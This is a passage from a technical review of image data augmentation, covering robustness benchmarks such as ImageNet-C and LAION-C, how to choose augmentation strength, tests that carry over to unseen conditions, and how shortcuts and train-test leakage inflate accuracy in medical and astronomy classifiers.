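The training method, PPO, divides an action's current probability by its probability when the robot took it, and limits the effect of ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. The robot always acts on clean pictures. If an action had a probability of 0.5 on the clean picture but gets 0.2 on the altered one, the ratio is 0.4, even though the actor hasn't learned anything. Grooten and Vanschoren measured large, unstable updates whenever the actor's pictures were altered, and they think PPO then cut off too many of them.

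The critic doesn't have this problem, because its target is the eventual success of the task, which an overlay doesn't change. It influences the actor through an error computed at each step:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $r_t$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount of 0.99. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a movement with no immediate reward, $\delta_t$ is 0.094, and the actor learns to repeat the movement. If an irrelevant reflection in the picture makes the critic estimate 0.4 instead, $\delta_t$ is −0.104, and the actor learns to avoid the movement even though it was good. A critic trained on altered pictures should make fewer such errors.

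This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is weak. Each setting had only one training run, in simulation. On moved cameras and sensor noise, π0.5 without augmentation led by up to 12 points at epoch 200 of 300, and the augmented version overtook it only in the last quarter of training. Earlier work on small convolutional controllers also found that altering both parts' images worked best. The collapse after altering the actor's images is more convincing, because it occurred in both models and was very large.

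### When very strong augmentation works

Combining many transforms worsened the robots' performance, as it had for classifiers on PACS, but it worked well on tissue slides. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) applied two to five random transforms to each picture, mostly changes of colour, brightness and sharpness over very wide ranges. They allowed at most one geometric transform per picture, to keep the tissue in the frame. They called this method StrongAugment and compared it with RandAugment, the similar TrivialAugment, and a version of RandAugment adapted to tissue stains.

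The networks learned to recognise prostate cancer from the slides of 30 patients in Helsinki. The score was AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both versions of RandAugment did about as well as StrongAugment on four other datasets. On a fifth, from Vancouver, they scored only 0.6 to 0.7, while StrongAugment still did well.

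Pohjonen and colleagues then prepared tissue from three new patients in four laboratories, on three types of glass slide, and scanned it with two scanners, which gave 72 slides. StrongAugment beat RandAugment by at least 0.03 on 24 slides, the stain version on 10 and TrivialAugment on 28. It was worse by that much on only one slide. The design isolates differences in preparation well, but three patients are too few to show much about variation in the disease.

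Wide ranges alone don't explain StrongAugment's advantage. TrivialAugment varied brightness over a slightly wider range, but StrongAugment scored 0.461 higher when Pohjonen and colleagues doubled the brightness of the test pictures. They suggest that the number of transforms per picture matters too. Tissue slides also suit strong augmentation because their labels depend little on colour. An earlier comparison slightly favoured light augmentation for tissue, but it tested the methods only on external datasets, and the Vancouver result shows how much the outcome of such a test depends on which datasets are available.

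### A procedure for choosing the strength

The choice should rest on domains that the model didn't train on, because pictures from the training domains tend to favour weak augmentation. Suppose a sweep over four strengths gives these accuracies:

| Strength | Training hospitals | Held-out hospital | Rarest class, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 70% | 60% |
| Mild | 93% | 78% | 66% |
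| Medium | 92% | 83% | 64% |
| Strong | 90% | 84% | 45% |

The training hospitals favour mild augmentation and the held-out average favours strong. Medium is the better choice, since it gives up one point of average accuracy to save 19 points on the rarest class. Finding such a setting takes six steps:

1. Set aside at least two domains, one for choosing the strength and one for the final test. Keep all pictures of the same patient or object on the same side of each split.
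2. Train one model without augmentation and measure its affinity for each candidate strength. Look at samples, and drop any strength at which people can no longer tell the classes apart.
3. Train at a few widely spaced strengths, including zero, and repeat each run. Angelakis and Rass got by with four runs per strength and steps of 3 to 4 percentage points, which took 112 models instead of the 1,860 that the original design would have required. Add finer steps only where accuracy changes quickly.
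4. Plot accuracy against strength with one line for each class and each domain, and plot false positives too. With 50 test pictures of a class and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, so a small dip in one class may be chance.
5. For each class that clearly loses, look at the pictures behind the new errors. If the labels are ambiguous, correct the labels. If another class is absorbing the pictures, weaken that class's augmentation.
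6. Decide in advance how large a loss in any class is acceptable, and choose the strength with the best held-out accuracy within that limit.

Setting a different strength for each class can give the model a cue to the label. If the program adds more noise to one class than to another, the model can predict the label from the amount of noise, just as it can from black corners when only the sick patients' scans are rotated. Crops of different sizes can leave a similar cue in how sharp the enlarged picture is. Kirichenko and colleagues' gains on ordinary photographs suggest that such cues did little harm there, but a team working with few classes and a plain background should test for them.

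## Testing whether the robustness carries over to unseen conditions

Testing a model on pictures from a held-out hospital covers only one new set of conditions, and labelled pictures from new places are expensive. Corruption benchmarks are cheaper because a program creates the new conditions by degrading existing test pictures. But a model can score well on them simply because its training included similar corruptions.

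### How corruption benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, the source of many of the results on noise training. Its 15 corruptions and five severities give 75 degraded versions of each picture. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a model's error rate $E_{s,c}$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$ by AlexNet's:

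$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose a model gets 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy pictures wrong as the fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% wrong. The model's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the two sums, 250/350, or 71%. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions.

Part of that advantage comes from the model's lower error on clean pictures, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version, which first subtracts each model's clean error. If the clean errors are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the fraction becomes (250 − 120)/(350 − 220), which is 100%. Fog raises both models' error by the same number of points. Their real results were similar. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but relative robustness had hardly changed since AlexNet.

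Averaging over severities also hides any changes in how models rank. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking can change as a corruption gets stronger, so the best model for a slight loss of contrast may not be the best for a severe one.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no shifts, rotations or covered objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set for movement, ImageNet-P, with short sequences in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel per frame or slowly turns. They count how often the model's prediction changes from one frame to the next. Comparing every frame with the first can give a very different number. If the prediction changes at the eleventh of 31 frames and then stays the same, the frame-to-frame count is one change in 30 steps (3%), but 21 of the 30 later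 frames (70%) differ from the first.

### When the training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it, but they allow training on other distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving out the exact test corruptions may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of transform other than motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. The networks trained with geometric transforms clearly beat one trained on clean pictures, but those trained with colour changes did not.

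The explanation is that the program, like AugMix, overlaid several transformed copies of a picture. Averaging the row 0 0 9 0 0 with copies shifted one pixel left and one pixel right gives 0 3 3 3 0. A camera that moves sideways during the exposure produces the same smear.

Mintun and colleagues then developed a measure of how closely an augmentation scheme resembles a corruption:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation only, and used the signals in its last hidden layer as a list of features, $\hat f(x)$, for any picture $x$.
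2. They described a transform $t$ by how much it changes those features on average over 100 pictures: $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$.
3. They described a corruption by averaging $f$ over 100 random examples of it.
4. They drew 100,000 random transforms from the augmentation scheme and measured the distance from the corruption to the nearest one.

This is the minimal sample distance:

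$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\Big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\Big\rVert$$

where $A$ is the set of transforms drawn from the scheme $p_a$, and $p_c$ is the distribution of the corruption.

They use the nearest transform instead of the average one because a network can learn a lot from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. Suppose the feature list has a single number and a corruption lies at 10. One scheme draws transforms at 0 in 95% of cases and at 9 in the other 5%, while another always draws them at 5. The first scheme's average is farther from the corruption (9.55 away, compared with 5), but its nearest transform is only 1 away, so the first scheme is more likely to help.

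To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues trained models with each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets of nine basic transforms, five geometric and four of colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of the benchmark, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and the model's error on it was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both ranked the schemes identically. Adding sideways shifts to a scheme brought it much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. Brightness was an exception to the general pattern, perhaps because it varies so much between pictures that the features capture it poorly.

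If augmentation helps because the augmented images resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training did about equally well on both sets. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-50, with the gain over standard training in brackets.

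| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| AutoAugment | 45.0% (+3.1) | 44.3% (+2.0) |
| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 47.6% (+5.7) | 44.2% (+1.9) |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in one square) | 50.7% (+8.8) | 43.4% (+1.1) |
| AugMix | 50.8% (+8.9) | 47.6% (+5.3) |
| Rusak and colleagues' generated noise | 51.2% (+9.3) | 46.1% (+3.8) |
| DeepAugment | 53.4% (+11.5) | 49.0% (+6.7) |
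| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.0% (+17.1) | 51.7% (+9.4) |

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network whose weights and signals it has randomly altered. The last three rows come from published models trained with different settings, so those gains are approximate.

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. Five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, and three of them did better on the new corruptions, so these corruptions are not simply harder.

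The results still depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been level with standard training. Training on repainted pictures lost 3.4 points even though they look like none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so resemblance to those corruptions doesn't fully explain the results.

All seven methods still beat standard training on the dissimilar corruptions, so some of the robustness carries over. A network that learns to cope with motion blur from overlaid shifts has generalised from a simple transform to a different one, which is useful if the camera will move. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many dissimilar transforms usually does little harm as long as a similar one is present. This favours using a broad range of transforms when the conditions are unknown, although combining transforms lowered accuracy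 on PACS and in the robot experiments.

Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary learning, with the augmentations as training examples and the corruptions as test examples. On this view, a benchmark with 15 corruptions is a tiny test set, and researchers who tune their methods on it need a second set of dissimilar transforms for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are a poor choice because they resemble the main 15. *BIRD* (2025) describes a test on these four after training the teacher models on the main corruptions, but one of the four, speckle noise, closely resembles the Gaussian and shot noise used in training. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) does better by reporting results on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones.

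### Which corruptions a benchmark covers

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure resemblance by training on one corruption and testing on another. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. Network 1 trains with corruption 1, network 2 with corruption 2, and network 0 with neither. The overlap is

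$$O=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{0}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose network 0 keeps 40% of its clean accuracy on either corruption, and networks 1 and 2 each keep 90% on their own corruption. If network 1 keeps 70% on corruption 2, it gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of the possible benefit. If network 2 keeps 60% on corruption 1, it gets 0.4, so the overlap is 0.5.

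In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped heavily, so the average counts resistance to damaged texture several times. Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions that overlapped with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C: a border of uniform colour around the picture, much like the fill around a rotated one, and a uniform square placed over part of it. On the border, the corruption error was 53% for a standard ResNet-50, 58% for the network trained with generated noise and 60% for DeepAugment, although both augmented networks had much lower errors than the standard one on ImageNet-C.

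### Web-scale models have seen the old corruptions

ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so heavy noise or fog was new to the networks of 2019. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such corruptions are no longer new to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the old corruptions and easily found similar pictures.

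Models trained on generated pictures, which tend to be clean, provide supporting evidence. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that SynCLR, one such model, classified 80.5% of clean pictures correctly but only 43.2% of those with shot noise. MoCo v3, trained on real photographs, scored 76.7% and 57.1%, respectively. The two models differ in other ways too, but the same gap appeared in every category of model tested.

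Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, again with five strengths each. A mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour. "Vertical lines" redraws the picture in short strokes, "glitched" displaces strips and colours, and "luminance" brightens and darkens the squares of a grid. The other two cover the picture with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs. The task has 16 broad classes, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and gave 11,400 answers.

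| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance | 23.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
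| Average | 19.9% | 54.1% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest average. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best-person average combines scores from different people. EVA-G's lead over that average comes entirely from the last three distortions.

To check that the task was solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned another vision transformer on the six distortions. Its average accuracy on them rose from 57.3% to 87.7%, while its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. But it reached only 14.3% at the strongest sticker setting, because the stickers covered about 92% of the object.

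Li and colleagues suspect that the models scored well on covered objects by using the visible background as a shortcut. The models also misclassified different pictures from the ones people did. These results show that the best models of 2024 could classify unfamiliar pictures well, but not that they recognised the objects the way people do. The pictures are now public, so newer models may have trained on them, and LAION-C could stop being a test of unseen conditions, as ImageNet-C did.

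### A control without overlapping augmentation

Retraining without the transforms that resemble the test conditions directly tests whether that resemblance explains a good result. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* for a factory inspection system that looks for products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The system's classifier learns from pictures of correct products and from copies edited to show a fault.

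In the test, each picture had an equal chance of being left unchanged, darkened by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrunk by 5, 10 or 15%. Efe and Temizel repeated this random assignment 100 times. The full training recipe varied brightness and size over the same ranges, so a good result could have come from training on the test conditions. They therefore trained a second version without brightness changes or shrinking. The table shows AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing.

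| Detector | Clean | Mixed conditions | Loss | Worst single condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 | 93.0% |
| No overlapping augmentation | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 | 91.0% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 29.6 | 61.9% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 34.1 | 78.0% |

The loss was almost the same with and without the overlap, so the overlap did not explain the robustness. The matching augmentations helped about as much on clean pictures (1.7 points) as under mixed conditions (1.6 points).

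CSAD and SALAD, two of the strongest earlier detectors, score a picture at least partly by its distance from normal ones. SALAD did better in its worst single condition than on the mixture. This can happen when lighting shifts the scores of normal and faulty products alike. For example, if a normal product scores 1 and a faulty one 3 in good light, and darkness adds 3 to both, the ranking is perfect within each condition. In the mixture, however, a normal product in the dark scores 4 and outranks a faulty one in good light at 3, so one of the four comparisons is wrong and AUROC falls to 75%. A separate alarm threshold for each lighting condition would fix this kind of loss, but it wouldn't help much with CSAD, which ranked products worse even within a single condition.

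The control removed only the transforms that obviously match the test. Blur, noise and compression stayed in both versions and may have contributed to the robustness. Efe and Temizel tested two kinds of synthetic change and make no claim about real ones. A photo taken in low light, for instance, has more sensor noise than one darkened artificially.

### Do synthetic gains reach natural shifts?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and concluded that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carries over to natural ones. The paper calls a shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified, as in ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

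Their measure corrects for the fact that better models tend to be better everywhere. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ones, using models with no special robustness training. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

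If models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 64% on a new test set, one that gets 67% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Among models with robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Training on far more data helped most consistently, but at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

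A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. On video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than predicted from their standard test accuracy, but ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without such training. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each model with the same model without the robustness intervention.

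In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed and collected new natural test sets as evidence. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. On it, DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 46.8%, while simple speckle noise raised it only to 37.9%. On 1,000 real blurry photographs, every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped.

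The results of their other tests were much closer to Taori and colleagues' view. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts classified 72.8% of North American images correctly but 43.3% of French ones, and AugMix raised the French figure only to 44.6%. Using an older camera lowered accuracy by just 1.4 points, so augmentation had little lost accuracy to recover. On clothing photographed at other sizes, angles and degrees of occlusion, no method improved accuracy much more than it did on ordinary pictures.

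Taori and colleagues in turn accept that DeepAugment with AugMix has an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The two groups therefore agree on more than their abstracts suggest, and much of the dispute is about which natural shifts to count. Mintun and colleagues plausibly suggest that gains on synthetic changes carry over to natural changes that look like them. That would explain why the gains carry over to blur and altered texture, which resemble what these augmentations do to a picture, but not to French architecture.

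Later evidence mostly fits this explanation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, average performance on synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.759 with performance in real bad weather and at night. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. These correlations use raw scores, without Taori and colleagues' correction, so they may partly reflect that better models do better everywhere.

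Training on more data, the remedy that Taori and colleagues favoured, has a similar problem, because the added data may resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimate that at least 7.9% of a cleaned-up LAION collection, or about 16 million pictures, are renditions such as drawings and paintings. When they trained CLIP only on 57 million natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles therefore came from having trained on those styles.

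Other researchers have made shifts that are both realistic and controlled. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 pictures taken with a real camera under different lights and settings, and reports that existing digital augmentations don't cover these changes. Adding the camera's variations to ordinary augmentation improved robustness, even on conventional benchmarks. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) used an image generator to make test pictures gradually less like the training pictures. RandAugment made every network tested more robust, but accuracy still fell by around 10% under the shift.

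### A test plan

A test of augmentation should separate general accuracy, resemblance to the test and robustness to new conditions. It needs five parts:

1. **An unaugmented baseline.** Train the same model from the same starting point without the augmentation under study, and repeat both versions several times. Report accuracy as well as losses, because a weak model has little to lose. One detector in Efe and Temizel's comparison lost only 3 points, but it had started at 57.3%, so it lost 41% of its margin over guessing.
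2. **Held-out transforms.** List every transform used in training, including any in pretraining. Tune on one set of corruptions and keep an unlike set for the final test, using the minimal sample distance or the overlap score to check that they differ.
3. **A no-overlap control.** If a training transform resembles a test condition, retrain without it. If the robustness disappears, the model may still suit that condition, but it gives no reason to expect robustness to others.
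4. **Held-out domains.** Test on whole hospitals, cameras or surveys that had no part in training or tuning, as Gao and colleagues did for targeted augmentation. Where no second site is available, photographing the same objects under new settings is a partial substitute. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a newer version of ImageNet-ES that does this with printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.
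5. **A worst-case search.** Search over shifts and angles, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and over noise levels too, within the range that keeps the label true. Give both models the same search and report its size.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Test | Unaugmented | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 92% | 92% |
| Corruptions similar to the training transforms | 60% | 80% |
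| Dissimilar corruptions | 61% | 65% |
| Held-out hospital | 70% | 72% |
| Worst of 100 small movements | 40% | 55% |

The augmentation works well against the disturbances it imitates and against small movements, but little of the gain carries over to the hospital pictures. The two-point gain there is also uncertain if the set has 1,000 independent pictures. For example, if the models disagree on 100 of them, with the augmented model right on 60 and the other on 40, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or one point, which is half the gain. Testing on pictures from a second hospital would be more informative than adding another thousand from the first, which couldn't show whether the gain depends on that hospital's scanner.

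## How augmentation can hide a distribution shift

Augmentation hides a distribution shift when the metrics developers monitor stay steady while the model does worse in a new domain, or soon will. This can happen in four ways. The transforms may leave a shortcut intact. Copies of the test images may end up in the training set. Developers may accept augmented images as a substitute for images from a new site, even though the two look quite different. And the software used to detect shifts after release may rely on features that training has made insensitive to them.

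### Shortcuts that the transforms leave intact

Turning pictures only discourages a network from relying on features that turning changes. In *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers*, Marinho (2026) measured how much else a network could use. The collection held 370 objects: 98 galaxies, 92 globular clusters (dense balls of old stars), 85 nebulae (clouds of gas and dust) and 95 open clusters (looser groups of stars). Marinho used 222 objects for training, 75 for choosing settings and 73 for the final test, and kept each object's three pictures, taken in different colours, in the same group. On each pass through the training data, the program used one of the eight turned and mirrored versions of each object's picture.

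Marinho trained a custom network from scratch and fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, then retrained all three on pictures with some of the information removed. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the four classes. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the network received | Custom network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 77.3% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
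| Full picture with the centre blacked out | 73.1% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Equally wide patch of sky for every object | 70.4% | 73.7% | 79.3% |
| That patch with the centre blacked out | 62.5% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

Two simple models scored 72.1% and 73.5%, though they used no pixels, only inputs such as the width of the field of view, the pixel scale and the object's catalogued size. On plain accuracy, the custom network beat the better of these models by only about three of the 73 test objects, and ResNet-50 beat it by about ten.

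The field of view is a likely shortcut. At least three quarters of the galaxy pictures cover 5 arcminutes of sky, while the typical open cluster picture covers 27 arcminutes. The program shrinks both to 224 pixels, so a star whose image is 4 arcseconds wide covers three pixels in the galaxy picture and about half a pixel in the cluster picture. Rotating or mirroring the pictures doesn't change these sizes, so a network can use them to tell the classes apart. Such a network could lose much of its accuracy on a survey that photographed every object with the same field of view, and ordinary tests within this collection would not reveal the problem.

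These baselines measure more than the shortcut. The field of view and pixel scale describe how the picture was taken, but the catalogue size describes the object, and using it to recognise a large cluster is legitimate. The black square covered only a sixteenth of the picture, so large nebulae and clusters extended beyond it on all sides. Giving every object an equally wide patch removed the difference in field, but it also reduced each picture to 16 by 16 blocks, so the lower scores partly reflect lost detail. Marinho concludes that high accuracy on new objects doesn't prove that a network learned their shapes, but doesn't claim that the networks ignored shape. The experiment had no version without augmentation, so it can't show whether the rotations made the networks rely on the shortcut more or less.

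A high score from a model that can't see the object suggests that the model relies on another cue, which developers can often remove directly once they know what it is. Waqas (2026), in *Sky Monitor AI*, trained networks to sort 8,806 frames from an observatory's sky camera into clear and cloudy. Each frame had the date printed on it. All the clear frames came from before 30 November, while cloudy ones continued until 19 December, so a network could score well by reading the date. Rotation would move the date but leave it legible. Waqas blacked out everything outside a circle of sky, which removed the date. Because a circle looks the same at every angle, the mask added no new cue about rotation. However, the Moon's phase also depends on the date, and a mask can't remove moonlight from the sky.

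### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a program makes eight versions of every picture and then randomly assigns 80% of the versions to training. The chance that a test version has none of the other seven versions of its picture in the training set is $0.2^7$, or one in 78,000. Nearly every test picture therefore has a close copy in the training set, and a network can answer by repeating the label it memorised for that copy. If the network would classify 80% of new pictures correctly but recognises half of the test pictures from memorised copies, it scores $0.5+0.5\times0.8=90\%$.

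In *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023) tested 11 combinations of when to augment and which subsets to augment. They had 11,759 photographs of bladder tissue from 90 slides, showing either inflammation or cancer, and made eight versions of each with quarter turns and flips. They trained four networks to tell the two conditions apart. The best accuracy was 99.38% when they augmented before separating the test set, and 97.15% when they separated it first. The apparent error rate was therefore more than three quarters lower when they augmented first, at 0.62% instead of 2.85%.

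In one arrangement from the same study, the team set the test photographs aside, augmented the rest, and only then divided those into a training set and a validation set, which decides when training stops. Validation accuracy was much higher than test accuracy, a gap that developers can look for as a symptom of this leak. The networks were slightly better than those from the other arrangements that kept the test photographs separate, probably because the training set held versions of more photographs. So this kind of leak can be harmless for deciding when to stop, but it makes the validation score useless as an estimate of accuracy. Ameen and colleagues also seem to have split by photograph, not by patient. If so, photographs of one slide could be in both the training and test sets, and even 97.15% may overstate accuracy on new patients.

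They also describe a breast cancer study by Zeng and Zhang that had two test sets. One came from a pool in which the researchers had already tripled many of the cancer patches by rotation, and the other came from 30 separate patients. The F1 score fell from 86.4% on the leaky set to 77.1% on the separate patients, but balanced accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. F1 depends on how common cancer is in the test set, and tripling those patches had changed that. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fairer comparison, and its small drop suggests that the leak mattered little there.

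Comparing published scores is an even less reliable way to measure leakage. Using the same Bangladeshi collection of photographs of the back of the eye, one group augmented before splitting and reported 96.1% accuracy, while another split first and reported 86.1%. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, list both results but warn that the groups used different selections of images, so the ten-point gap isn't all due to leakage. The collection also contained copies before anyone augmented it. Their audit found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis.

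A related fault is putting similar but distinct images in both the training and test sets, and its effect is easier to measure. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans tissue as a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices share nearly the same structures and noise. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained the same network on three public datasets, one of them in two versions. They split the slices between training and test sets either at random or with each patient's or scan's slices kept together.

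| Collection | Split by slice | Split by scan or patient | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIMS, breast tissue | 97.8% | 93.5% | 4.3 points |
| Srinivasan, retina | 89.9% | 60.3% | 29.6 points |
| Kermany version 2, retina | 77.0% | 66.9% | 10.1 points |
| Kermany version 3, retina | 73.8% | 67.1% | 6.7 points |

The Kermany collection also came with a ready-made split. In version 2, the training and test sets overlapped by 92%, and the network scored 91.1%, about 24 points more than with a proper split. Tampu and colleagues suggest that leakage raises scores least where the task is already easy, as it was for breast tissue. They point out that having augmented copies of an image in both the training and test sets would have a similar effect to having neighbouring slices in both, but they didn't measure it. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019)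 cites a related fault in a study of repeated brain scans, where splitting by image raised accuracy by 8 points.

Leakage between the training and test sets hides a distribution shift because the test then measures whether the network has memorized specific images, and a network can do that while failing on every new scanner. The most direct way to expose a leak is to split the data again by patient or object, retrain, and see how far the score falls.

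### Augmented pictures as a false new site

A team with no images from a second hospital may try to simulate them by adding noise or rotation to its validation images. This tests only the differences that the augmentation program imitates. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, warns that a model can overfit the characteristics of augmented data, and that a test set augmented in the same way can't reveal this. For example, if every training image has been rotated slightly, interpolation has softened all of them. A network may come to rely on that softness, and it will do well on validation images rotated by the same program. Its score may drop on unaltered images from a sharper scanner.

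Ameen and colleagues nevertheless recommend augmenting the test set, after separating it from the rest. Their networks trained without augmentation scored clearly lower on rotated copies of the test photographs than on the originals. Since a slide has no natural "up", the rotated copies were just as valid, and the lower score was more realistic. This supports adding copies when the team knows that such variation will occur in use. But the copies add no new patients or tissue. With 1,000 independent pictures and 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points. Counting eight versions of each as 8,000 independent pictures would wrongly shrink it to 0.24 points.

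The gap between datasets that an augmented validation set would have to imitate can be very large. Sourav and colleagues trained a system on the Bangladeshi eye photographs, augmenting only the training part, and fixed its decision rule before testing it elsewhere. On their own test photographs, the system correctly cleared 93% of eyes without glaucoma. On REFUGE, which was photographed with a different camera, it cleared only 41%, while still catching 95% of the glaucoma cases. REFUGE has 80 eyes with glaucoma and 720 without, so the system flagged 76 eyes correctly and about 424 incorrectly.

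The patients and the doctors' labelling methods also differed, so the camera may not be the only cause. The original collection has no patient identifiers, so the 93% may be somewhat inflated. One part of the system used only the area around the optic nerve and outlines drawn there by another network. Alone, it correctly identified 60% of healthy REFUGE eyes, while the combined vote of the three networks that used the whole photograph identified 24%. Removing most of the irrelevant picture therefore reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

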